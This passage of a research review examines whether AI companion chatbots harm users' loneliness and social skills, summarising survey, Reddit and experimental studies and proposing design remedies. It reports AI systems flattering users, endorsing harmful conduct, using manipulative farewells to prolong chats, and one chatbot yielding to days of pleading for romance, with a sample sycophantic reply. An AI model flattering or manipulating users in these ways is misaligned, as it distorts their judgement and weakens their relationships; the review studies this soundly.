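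Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by simulating people's chatbot use between the surveys as a blend of the starting and final figures. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the starting figures. That could mean recent use matters more than earlier use, but the same pattern would appear if people chat more when they already feel bad.

#### Who came back

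Most of the people who did not return were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Their absence can still distort the results. Average life satisfaction among the Character.AI users fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but people with lower well-being at the start were more likely to return, so the average would have fallen even if nobody's life satisfaction had changed.

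Heavy users were less likely to return, which is a more serious problem for a study of heavy use. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. This method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they feel. They used the number of tasks each person had previously completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. It may not be a perfect choice, since someone who fills in thousands of online surveys may also spend more time at home alone.

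The correction also can't fully account for reasons that nobody measured.

### What Replika users write on Reddit

Reddit posts avoid some of these problems, because people wrote them at the time and didn't know researchers would study them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika". They compared what 1,984 of these users wrote in the year before and the year after their first post on a Replika forum. Each comparison group had posted about something else, such as ChatGPT and similar chatbots, voice assistants, or films and cute animals. The researchers matched the groups on how often they posted, the words they used and how much distress they had already expressed.

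They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{Replika}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

Subtracting the comparison group's change removes trends that affected everyone on Reddit. Comparing people with their own past removes lasting differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the share of posts expressing each kind of distress rose among Replika users than in the comparison group.

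| Posts expressing | Compared with users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with people who did not post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

All of these increases are statistically significant. In another analysis, the researchers put the difference in loneliness at 63% to 106%. The two sets of figures are compatible because few posts expressed loneliness to begin with, so an extra one in every 200 can roughly double the total.

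The comparison with ChatGPT users is the most useful, because it suggests that the rise doesn't happen to chatbot users in general. But the method can't account for other changes in people's lives around the time they joined the forum. One post, paraphrased in the study, came from someone who had been losing friends and wanted to know whether Replika could help. If that person's posts became lonelier over the next year, the lost friends would explain it at least as well as the app.

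Several features of the study could also exaggerate the effect. The researchers treated someone's first post on a Replika forum as the start of their Replika use, although that person might already have had the app for a year. They analysed people's whole Reddit history, so the later period includes posts on those forums, where loneliness is a natural subject. Their software for detecting loneliness was trained on posts from a forum for lonely people, and it might also flag a user who writes that Replika has made her feel less alone. Many of the posts date from after February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play, so some of the distress may have come from losing a companion.

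Aalto University's article *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Replika users on Reddit as one of the first causal, long-term examinations of its kind, but the paper itself states that the study cannot establish true causality. In the article, researcher Talayeh Aledavood says that AI support makes human relationships seem more demanding, so that "over time, people stop reaching out". The Reddit data are weak evidence for this. Relative to how much they posted, Replika users replied to others less than users of ChatGPT or voice assistants did, but no less than people who didn't post about AI.

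### Feeling better while seeing less of others

A companion could also improve someone's mood while weakening their friendships. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in *Psychology & Marketing* that looked at these effects separately. The researchers began with online comments about Replika. One user said their stress had gone "down to almost zero", and another said they hardly had time left to meet friends.

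In the next experiment, 167 university students read about an interaction with a chatbot and imagined taking part. Those who read about an emotionally intelligent chatbot reported better psychological well-being but worse social well-being than those who read about a robotic one. In another experiment with 350 students, both effects were stronger when students imagined seeing the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world.

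Because the students were in an experiment, recent break-ups or lonely temperaments are unlikely to explain the difference. But students who had just read about a very understanding chatbot could only predict that they would see less of their friends, since their social lives had no time to change. The results show that people expect this trade-off, and the online comments show that some users believe they have made it.

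### Whether there is a vicious circle

If lonely people turn to AI companions and the companions make them lonelier, the two effects could reinforce each other. Stanford HAI's article warns of this vicious circle, and Folk and Dunn's results on emotional isolation are consistent with it. How much it matters depends on how strong each effect is.

Suppose that one standard deviation of extra loneliness raises chatbot use four months later by 0.1 standard deviations, and that chatbot use raises later loneliness by the same amount. One trip round the circle then adds only 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 standard deviations. Repeated trips add up, because loneliness and habits both persist. If 70% of each carries over from one survey to the next (*a* and *c* in the earlier equations), a lasting cause of loneliness, such as living far from friends, eventually has this many times its usual effect:

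$$\frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{0.1 \times 0.1}{(1 - 0.7)(1 - 0.7)}} \approx 1.12$$

Under these assumptions, the feedback loop makes people about 12% lonelier than the original cause alone would. That increase is worth avoiding, but it doesn't keep growing.

The available data don't suggest a widespread spiral either. Average social use of chatbots did not change significantly during Folk and Dunn's year-long study, and about a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had stopped using the app.

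Both links could still be much stronger for a few people than they are on average. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, conclude that some users gain social confidence while others risk further isolation. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 companion users. One of them, a woman aged 18 to 24, said she no longer saw the need for friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put people first and planned to go out more, but she usually ended up alone in bed, chatting with Replika.

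## Whether people lose what human relationships teach

A man can see his friends every week and still learn less from them if a chatbot has already told him he was right in last week's argument. He can also use the chatbot to put off difficult conversations that he would get better at with practice. Critics expect people like him to get worse at apologising, comforting others and disagreeing.

This part of the critics' case has the least direct evidence. People can report how lonely they feel, but researchers have to watch someone apologise to know how well they do it. Most studies instead measure related things, such as whether people intend to apologise or whom they would rather confide in.

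### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots approve of what their users do. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, more than 11,000 messages in which someone described a situation or an action, and counted how many replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do.

Human advisers endorsed the person's action in 39% of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. Another 2,000 messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a dispute. The forum's voters had blamed all of these people, but the models sided with 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

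The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirms users' actions 49% more often than humans do. This appears to be the average of gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. It can't be a ratio, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero. That rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts that voters had condemned.

The percentages leave out replies that took no clear side. On the requests for advice, the typical model gave an explicit verdict in only 885 of 3,027 replies. Chatbots may therefore avoid giving a verdict more often than they flatter, although Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval.

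Strangers on Reddit may also be the wrong people to compare chatbots with. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made this objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*. Meng accepted that the experiments had shown cause and effect but pointed out that humans flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Meng added that a less flattering chatbot might seem less empathetic.

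In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues answered that the right comparison depends on what people take the chatbot to be. They had compared the chatbots with people who had no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as a neutral outside opinion. Paid online workers gave similar results to Reddit voters. Cheng and colleagues said it is an open question whether close friends' advice would differ more or less from a chatbot's.

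Whether people lose lessons by confiding in a chatbot depends on what they would have learned from a friend or relative instead. A student who complains about his flatmate to his brother may get as much sympathy as a chatbot would give him. But his brother may have met the flatmate, and may remember that the student fell out with his previous flatmate too.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, whose average age was 38. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum in which voters had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising or changing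 their behaviour. In the third experiment, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

The table shows how people who got the flattering replies differed from those who got the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
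| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, in which people discussed a quarrel of their own. Flattery lowered their willingness to repair it by half a point, or about 10%. They had probably made up their minds about much of the quarrel before they started typing.

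It is also unclear whether flattery or criticism changed people's responses. Every participant received one or the other, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. Flattery may have made people more stubborn, criticism may have made them more apologetic, or both may have happened. If the effect came mostly from criticism, a flattering chatbot leaves people roughly as they were, and the harm is that they miss advice that would have changed their minds.

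A friendly tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. The UK trial by Kirk and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of warmth and agreement, but this result suggests that in quarrels, at least, the harm comes from agreement. A chatbot could presumably be kind to the student about his bad evening and still ask who had been washing the pans.

Flattery affected people equally whether they thought a human or an AI had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed human more. So a flattering friend would probably do the same harm. But a chatbot is available after every quarrel, and it sides with its user more readily than strangers do.

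People preferred the chatbot that flattered them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", and flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Myra Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations (Stanford University, 2026). Her experiments can't confirm this, because they measured people's intentions just after a single exchange, and someone who doesn't intend to apologise may still know how to.

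Flattery would have to reduce people's practice at apologising for a long time before they lost the skill. In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote to the person they had quarrelled with, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. If this gap carried over fully to real life, a woman who took all twelve of her quarrels in a year to a flattering chatbot would apologise or admit fault in six of them instead of nine. Six times a year is probably enough to stay in practice, so the three missing apologies would damage her friendships well before they damaged her skills.

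### From a work email to a confidant

Many people who discuss their quarrels with a chatbot didn't plan to. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional support usually begins during some other task. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email and starts complaining about the colleague it is for, or someone asks for help writing an apology text and mentions how guilty they feel. The chatbot comforts them as well as writing the draft, and the next time they bring up their feelings sooner. Shi and colleagues compare this to the way people who work together become friends.

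OpenAI and Anthropic report that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude are for emotional support, though the total number of interactions is enormous. In a US survey that Shi and colleagues cite, about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support.

Shi and colleagues also argue that each good experience influences whom people turn to next. Someone who confides in a colleague and gets a kind response will probably confide in them again, and may gradually stop confiding in others. They expect this effect to be stronger with AI.

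Their main evidence comes from the trial by MIT and OpenAI, which randomly assigned people different topics to discuss with ChatGPT. At the start and after 28 days, participants said whether they would rather talk about personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Daily conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Any topic | −5.4% | +9.5% |
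| Non-personal topics | Little change | Little change |

The people who could discuss anything provide the best evidence on whether users start confiding in a chatbot without intending to, since nobody had told them to be personal. Their preferences shifted in the same direction as those of the people assigned personal topics, but by less. Using a chatbot only for impersonal subjects doesn't seem to change people's preferences.

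Part of the shift may come from people learning what a chatbot can do. In De Freitas's experiments, people expected to feel lonelier after a conversation with a chatbot than they did, so a month of conversations might correct a low opinion of chatbots. That would explain why preference for AI rose, but it explains the fall in preference for humans less well, unless people treated the two as competing options.

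Shi and colleagues accept that stated preferences may not match what people do. In the same trial, the topic of conversation did not significantly affect how much people socialised. The question was also about personal issues in general. Someone might prefer to tell an AI about a bad day and still have the awkward conversation with their boss, so the stated preferences are only indirect evidence about avoidance.

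### What young adults in AI romances say they learned

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had confided in a chatbot for up to two years and could describe how it had affected their other relationships. One woman grew up in a family where people lashed out when frustrated. The chatbot kept asking how she felt, and she learned to pause and name the emotion before acting on it. She says she is now more patient when other people lose their tempers. But she also finds it hard to comfort someone who is having a bad time, and thinks she lost some of this ability because she was constantly the one being comforted.

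Her account is plausible because noticing your own feelings and looking after someone else's are different skills, and the companion gave her a lot of practice but only at the first. Another participant said he did most of the talking in his AI relationship and "did not really ask how she felt".

A second woman spent her nights texting an AI girlfriend until she fell asleep, and stopped joining calls with her friends. She later called the relationship "a trial run". The companion had kept telling her that she was funny and should talk to people. When she started college, she made many friends whom she might otherwise have felt too awkward to approach. A researcher who surveyed her during the relationship would have recorded her withdrawal from her friends but missed the new friendships that a survey a few months later would have found.

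Others changed in ways their partners might not welcome. One woman had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim" of her AI relationship. A man found himself wishing for a slightly more obedient partner, though he admitted that this wasn't realistic.

Thirteen of the 16 had conflicts with their companions, and seven broke up with them, though five of those seven went back. But conflict with a chatbot could teach someone to keep pressing after a refusal, even though a person who had said no for days would want them to stop. One woman told a general-purpose chatbot that she loved it, and it replied that she should love someone in the real world. She pleaded for three or four days, saying that the refusals hurt her, until it agreed to be with her.

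The boyfriend might describe these changes differently, and so might the new friends at college.

### Practice with an AI partner

People's own accounts are a particularly weak guide to this kind of skill. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had 968 Americans offer support by text to an AI that played someone in trouble, such as someone who had just lost a job. Afterwards, 87% thought they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood. A language model that scored the conversations rated 9% as having done so effectively. More importantly, people's ratings of themselves were almost unrelated to their scores.

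The same experiment tested whether people could improve. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. Between conversations, some received written feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human coach, some got both and the rest got neither. The AI coach raised people's scores by 0.98 standard deviations compared with no training, the videos by 0.55 and the combination by 1.26. Coached participants asked more questions, acknowledged feelings more often and gave less unwanted advice.

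People who practised without feedback hardly improved. Only 3% of them gained more than measurement error could explain, compared with 22% of those with the AI coach. So talking to an AI is not training in itself, even when someone spends the whole conversation trying to comfort it. People who use a companion in the usual way get even less practice at comforting, because the companion comforts them.

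Human judges' preferences broadly matched the scoring model's ratings of which conversations were better. The paper reports that a gain as large as the coach produced would lead a judge to prefer the later conversation two-thirds of the time, but the researchers' statistical model implies only about 58%. Every conversation was with an AI, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone became better at comforting a person.

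#### Arguing with a researcher

An earlier experiment did include a person. In *Rehearsal* (2023), researchers used a short video and a list of strategies to teach 40 people to resolve conflicts. Half of them also practised on a simulator built on GPT-4, which played characters such as an angry boss or colleague. After each message, it showed them what else they could have said and how the character would have responded to each alternative.

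Everyone then had an argument by text with a researcher who didn't know which training each person had received. Those who had used the simulator made about twice as many cooperative moves, such as proposing a solution or asking about the other side's interests, and 67% fewer competitive moves, such as threats. They did about the same as the others on a quiz about the strategies, so they seem to have learned how to act in an argument rather than facts about arguing.

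The researchers first had to make the simulator less accommodating, because with ordinary instructions GPT-4 gave in too quickly and offered solutions even when the user had made no effort to resolve the dispute. Someone who rehearses a difficult conversation with an ordinary companion may therefore expect the real one to go more easily than it will.

The final argument was still a role-play, held by text soon after training, and the participants would never have to work with the researcher again.

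#### Conversations with autistic people

The best evidence that practice with AI carries over to people comes from Noora, a program for autistic people who want help responding to other people's feelings. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested it on 30 people aged 11 to 35. Noora makes a remark such as "My current job is too stressful", asks whether it is positive or negative, then asks for a reply. It explains what was good or bad about the reply and, if necessary, suggests a better one. Half the participants did about ten of these exchanges a day, five days a week, for four weeks, while the other half waited.

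Before and after, everyone had a 20-minute video call with a specialist who made similar remarks during ordinary conversation. The specialist almost never knew who had used Noora. Suitable responses rose from 17% to 51% among those who had used it, and from 29% to 31% among those who had waited.

The Noora group started lower, so some of its gain could be a recovery from an unusually poor first conversation, but the group also finished 20 points ahead. A more serious problem is that, after a technical fault, the researchers replaced the first ten people assigned to Noora with later recruits, so chance alone no longer determined who was in which group. The study also measured a narrow skill, since "Bummer" counted as a suitable response to hearing about someone's terrible day.

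A second study ran the test in a workplace. Dolan (2026) reports in *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication* that three hospital interns used Noora before or after their shifts, and job coaches made remarks to them during the day about things like a mistake at work. The researchers staggered the starting dates to see whether each intern improved only after starting to use Noora, and all three did. One went from responding with empathy about half the time to between 75% and 100% of the time. In Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism*, a member of the team says that much research shows autistic students improving within a program but doesn't show that the improvement carries over to real life.

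Noora is very unlike an AI companion. Users can't choose the subject, it corrects them, and it doesn't hold open-ended conversations. Its designers set these limits partly because they feared autistic users might otherwise treat it as a friend and become more isolated.

#### Couples and anxious people

A sympathetic chatbot can also leave relationships unharmed. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, recruited 258 people who had a specific problem with their partner. About half discussed it for 20 to 30 minutes with a chatbot instructed to act as a relationship therapist. The others wrote about a disagreement with their partner from a neutral third party's viewpoint, an exercise that had helped couples in earlier research.

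Both groups reported improvements on 13 of 14 measures, including satisfaction with the relationship, and these lasted at least two weeks. The chatbot did about as well as the writing. The study had no group that did neither, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. It also didn't survey the partners. Still, participants discussed a real grievance with a chatbot instructed to validate them, and there is no sign that they became more hostile. The chatbot was also instructed to ask questions and to withhold advice for at least ten exchanges, which may be why its sympathy didn't have the effect that flattery had in Cheng's experiments.

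For social anxiety, the well-tested treatment most like an AI companion is virtual reality, in which patients face simulated people such as an audience. *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*, a review covering six studies of social anxiety, describes two trials in which virtual reality worked about as well as facing real situations, with benefits lasting at least six months in one of them. In a third trial, both methods helped, but real encounters reduced a wider range of problems, including the fear of being judged badly. So anxious people can learn something from artificial company, provided that it makes them face what they fear, which a companion chosen for its gentleness wouldn't do.

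Language models are only beginning to be used this way. Wang and Hong (2026), in *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*, built a tool that writes vivid personal scenes for people to imagine, an exercise therapists already use with patients. Nineteen people with symptoms of social anxiety tried it, and the results suggest that it can help people prepare for situations they dread. The study examined whether such a tool is practical, and doesn't show whether participants then coped better with those situations.

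### Why teenagers may be different

Developmental psychologists have long thought that children learn something from quarrelling with each other that adults can't teach them. Jean Piaget argued in 1932 that a child can obey a parent's ruling without understanding it, but two children who disagree about the rules of marbles are equals. Neither can impose a rule, so to keep playing, each has to work out what the other will accept.

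Later research fits this account. A 2001 meta-analysis led by psychologist Brett Laursen found that young children often settle conflicts with their peers by coercion, and that negotiation becomes more common as they grow up. This suggests that people learn to negotiate during the years when many of them first try AI companions. It doesn't prove that quarrels cause the improvement, because teenagers are also maturing in other ways.

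A companion can't easily replace this practice. It doesn't have a parent's authority or a stake in the game. But most teenagers have to spend all day with classmates they didn't choose, so they get more compulsory practice than an adult who lives alone and works from home. The worry is greatest for teenagers who have already withdrawn from others, or who use a companion to avoid the quarrels that matter most to them, such as those with a close friend.

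Surveys of teenagers have mostly asked what they do with chatbots. Cheng and colleagues cite Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, which found that nearly a third of US teenagers had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. Some of them may have told a friend later. In the same survey, about four in ten teenage users of companions said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with a companion. That is encouraging, but it relies on the kind of self-assessment that had almost no relation to performance in Kumar's experiment.

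Figures on romance need even more care. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, in which about one in five high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. The share who had one themselves could be much lower, because if one student in a class of thirty has an AI boyfriend and everybody knows about it, all thirty can truthfully answer yes.

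The experiments provide little evidence about this age group. Chen and Hiniker's participants were 18 or over, and the average participant in Cheng's experiments was 38. A 14-year-old girl has been through fewer quarrels, so she might be more easily persuaded that one was entirely the other girl's fault. But she might trust the chatbot less than a 38-year-old does, or have to sort the quarrel out anyway because she sees the other girl in class the next morning. Noora's trial included adolescents, but it tested a training program on people who had difficulty with one particular skill.

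### Measuring social skill over years

The chatbot trials described here lasted about a month at most, but critics worry about effects over years. Testing their claim would require measuring the same people's social skills repeatedly, preferably starting before most of them use companions.

Psychologists already have suitable methods. Joseph Allen, at the University of Virginia, has followed 184 people from the age of 13 into adulthood. When they were teenagers, his team filmed them trying to resolve a disagreement with a close friend and responding when the friend asked for help with a problem. Researchers could film children in the same situations every year from age 12 to 18. The people scoring the films shouldn't know which children use a chatbot. The friends should also give ratings, since they know what happens off camera, such as whether the child apologized after an argument.

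The researchers would also need records from the apps, because people are poor at estimating their own use. The study would have to find out whether a girl who told an AI companion about a quarrel with a friend then spoke to that friend.

The study would need to be fairly large. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 390 people in each, by the formula used earlier for the French trial. If a third of them dropped out over the six years, the researchers would have to start with nearly 600 in each group. If only one teenager in twenty became a heavy user, the researchers would have to either enroll about 12,000 children or recruit heavy users directly, after some of the change had already happened.

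No one could randomly assign children to six years with an AI companion. But researchers could randomly assign adults who already use one to either the ordinary version or a version that asks about the other person's side of a quarrel. They could then film both groups with their friends a year later. This would show whether flattery affects how people behave as well as what they intend.

The long study could show whether companions harm teenagers' social skills. If they do, heavy users should fall steadily behind classmates who did equally well in the first film, and heavy users who see less of their friends should fall furthest behind. If awkward teenagers are simply more likely to want a companion, the gap should already appear in the first film and stay about the same size.

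## Design choices that could protect human relationships

A developer that wants its chatbot to do less damage to users' friendships can change how the chatbot replies, what the app does around the conversation, or what the model learns from in training. Researchers have tested some of these changes in trials, but the case for others rests mainly on argument or on trials of something slightly different.

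| Remedy | Harm it targets | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Less relationship-seeking manner | Attachment without lasting benefit | Trial |
| Replies that give the other person's side | Stubbornness after a quarrel | Trials, measuring intentions |
| Prompts to contact a friend | Confiding less in people | Argument |
| Rehearsal with feedback | Avoiding hard conversations | Trials, mostly ending in role-play |
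| Break reminders and time limits | Very long use | Argument |
| Clean exits | Pressure to stay | Trial, measuring time spent |
| Less memory of emotional conversations | Attachment | Argument; a trial found little effect |
| Training on results after weeks | Warmth that wears off | Argument from a trial's findings |
| Notice and help before a change | Distress at losing a companion | Experiment on notice, forum data on help |

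### A less relationship-seeking manner

Developers can reduce chatbot behaviour that encourages users to form a bond, such as claiming to have feelings or seeming personally invested. The best evidence for this comes from the UK trial, in which Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's manner. The warmer versions made people more attached without improving their health over the month, and people grew to like the colder versions.

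People who used the warmer versions also placed the chatbot 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They rated AI 11 points higher for seeming conscious and 5 points higher for actually being conscious. Making chatbots less relationship-seeking might therefore prevent some confusion about what they are, without interrupting the conversation with reminders.

Turning a chatbot's warmth down too far can leave people feeling worse. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. But developers can make chatbots less warm than is typical without going that far. With no steering, the trial's chatbot was less relationship-seeking than the typical 2025 model, and few people felt worse after saying goodbye to it.

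Some developers let users choose between a warm and a businesslike manner. This respects people's preferences, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the manner users choose affects how much AI companionship they want later. Most users would also choose on first impressions, when warmth has its biggest advantage.

### Kind replies that give the other side

The student who has quarrelled with his flatmate tells his companion that she accused him of never cleaning the kitchen, that he called her controlling, and that he doesn't want to see her. A sycophantic reply might read:

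> You deserve to feel comfortable in your own home, and she had no right to go after you like that. You were just being honest when you called her controlling. You can stay in your room for as long as you need. I'm always here, and I'll never judge you.

A supportive but honest reply could be just as sympathetic:

> That sounds like a miserable evening. It's hard to relax in a flat when someone there is angry with you. I've only heard your side, though, and calling her "controlling" probably hurt her. Who has been doing the washing-up this month? If she has a point, you could knock on her door tomorrow and start by saying sorry for that word. We can work out the first sentence now, and then I hope you get some sleep.

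In the second reply, the companion doesn't assume that the flatmate is right, since it can't know. It asks about something the student may not have noticed, gives him a reason to speak to her, and lets the conversation end.

Cheng's experiments support this kind of reply. People who read criticism of their behaviour were more willing to repair a quarrel than people who read flattery. A friendly tone made no difference, so developers can keep a sympathetic tone. But the experiments measured only what people intended to do, and didn't check whether they did it. Companies also have a reason to hesitate, because people said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot.

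OpenAI has chosen a milder approach for big personal decisions. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether to break up with her boyfriend. The company wants ChatGPT to ask questions and weigh the pros and cons with her instead of giving an answer. This avoids flattery, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval, so a chatbot may have to spell out how the other person probably sees things.

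A rule that chatbots should always help users see the other person's point of view would sometimes hurt people. A woman whose partner threatens her doesn't need that help. The chatbot has only her account to go on, so it would need to ask about fear and safety before asking her to consider his side.

### Prompts to contact someone

Shi and colleagues propose that chatbots periodically encourage users to share the worries they confide with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional as well. They also propose that chatbots point out when a conversation that began as a task has turned into emotional support, because users may not notice the change. Their evidence is that a month of conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences towards confiding in AI. This supports their account of the problem but doesn't show that either measure would solve it.

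The UBC trial gives some indirect support for prompting users to text other people, since texting a fellow student relieved loneliness and chatting with a supportive chatbot didn't. But the researchers supplied the fellow student, whereas a prompt helps only if the user has somebody to text and that person replies.

OpenAI already trains ChatGPT to encourage human contact. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a sample reply to someone who prefers talking to AI over real people. In it, ChatGPT says, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them," and notes that real people can surprise and challenge the user. But ChatGPT also offers to be there at any time and ends by asking what makes talking to it easier, which invites another message.

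A specific suggestion would probably work better than a general one. "Have you told your brother about this?" is easier to act on than advice to seek support, and it sounds less like a script.

### Rehearsal that ends in a real conversation

People already use chatbots to prepare for difficult conversations, and OpenAI presents this as a good use of ChatGPT. One of its examples is a user who wants help before a tough talk with a boss and gets practice scenarios or a pep talk.

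Trials suggest that practice helps when it comes with feedback. Training on a conflict simulator made people more cooperative in a later argument with a researcher. An AI coach improved people's supportive messages, while practice without feedback barely improved them. A companion designed to help the student would therefore have to comment on his attempts. It would also have to play a flatmate who doesn't give in at once. GPT-4 gave in at once until researchers changed its instructions.

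Helping someone rehearse a difficult conversation is easier than getting them to have it. Someone can rehearse every night for a month, feel a little calmer each time and never have the conversation, so that rehearsal becomes another way of avoiding it. A companion could ask the user to choose a day for the conversation, stop after two or three rehearsals, and ask afterwards what the other person said. This design follows from exposure theory, which holds that people learn from what actually happens. The trials of Noora, a program for autistic people, come closest to testing it, because specialists or job coaches checked whether users responded better in live conversation.

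The real conversation could still go badly, and a program that had urged him to have it would have made his week worse, so the program should leave the decision to him.

### Break reminders and time limits

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown the message "is this a good time for a break?" during long sessions. In OpenAI's illustration, the two buttons underneath are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither is labelled as a way to stop. OpenAI announced the reminders without reporting any effect on use or well-being, and said it would keep adjusting when they appear.

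The evidence for targeting long sessions is weaker than it looks. Heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial ended up lonelier, but they had chosen how long to chat, so heavy use may not have been the cause. The French trial randomly assigned people to chat, and they ended up lonelier even though a short conversation each day was enough to meet the request. Many of them would never have seen a reminder that appears only after a long session. People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, but that is a far bigger change than seeing a pop-up.

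Character.AI has gone much further for teenagers. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November 2025. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. The company also introduced age checks and promised teenagers other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the ban on open-ended chat took effect that day, and says parents can see reports on their child's activity and time spent on the app.

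According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not engage in romantic role-play with users the company knows or predicts to be under 18, or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. The system also encourages teenagers to take breaks and gives parents tools to manage their children's use.

Time limits are easy to understand and enforce, but they are crude because they count time spent planning an apology the same as time spent avoiding one.

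### Clean exits

When a user says goodbye, the companion can simply say goodbye back. In De Freitas's experiment, people who got an ordinary farewell left sooner than people who got a manipulative one, but the experiment didn't measure whether they slept better or saw more of their friends.

Users would lose almost nothing from this remedy, and those who enjoy a clingy character in a story could ask for one. Companies that earn money from extra messages would lose some of that income. A companion can still be warm when it lets someone leave, and some people felt worse after saying goodbye to Kirk's coldest chatbot, which suggests that it should be. It can wish the student good night and say it hopes tomorrow goes well.

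### Limits on memory

Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap how much a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next. They argue that memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment.

The UK trial gives little reason to expect that limiting a chatbot's memory would help much. Participants noticed when their chatbot remembered earlier conversations, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without memory. Yet memory had no effect on most outcomes. It moved people about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, roughly a fifth of the effect of a relationship-seeking manner. People also thought the warmer versions knew them better, even when those versions had no memory of earlier conversations.

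The subject of conversation mattered more. People who discussed personal topics relied on the chatbot more than people who debated politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. They were also more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, by 4 points in the first week and 9 in the fourth. Even if a developer limits what the chatbot remembers about a user's feelings, the user's reliance could still grow for as long as they keep discussing those feelings.

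Memory also makes other remedies possible. A companion that remembers past conversations can notice that the student has complained about his flatmate for three weeks without speaking to her, or ask how the apology went. OpenAI combines safety signals from several conversations to spot users at risk of harming themselves or others, because the danger may not be clear from a single message.

Users may also object. The companion app Chai tested showing people only the last 14 days of their chat history. According to Do and colleagues, some were upset because they liked to reread and resume old conversations.

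### Training on results after several weeks

Developers usually train chatbots on how people rate single replies. They could instead judge a chatbot by how its users are doing a month later. The timing matters because, in Kirk's trial, the relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month.

A developer might weigh that benefit against the 6 extra points of sadness that people with those versions felt when the week's conversations ended:

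$$\text{value of warmth} = \text{extra engagement} - w \times \text{extra sadness}$$

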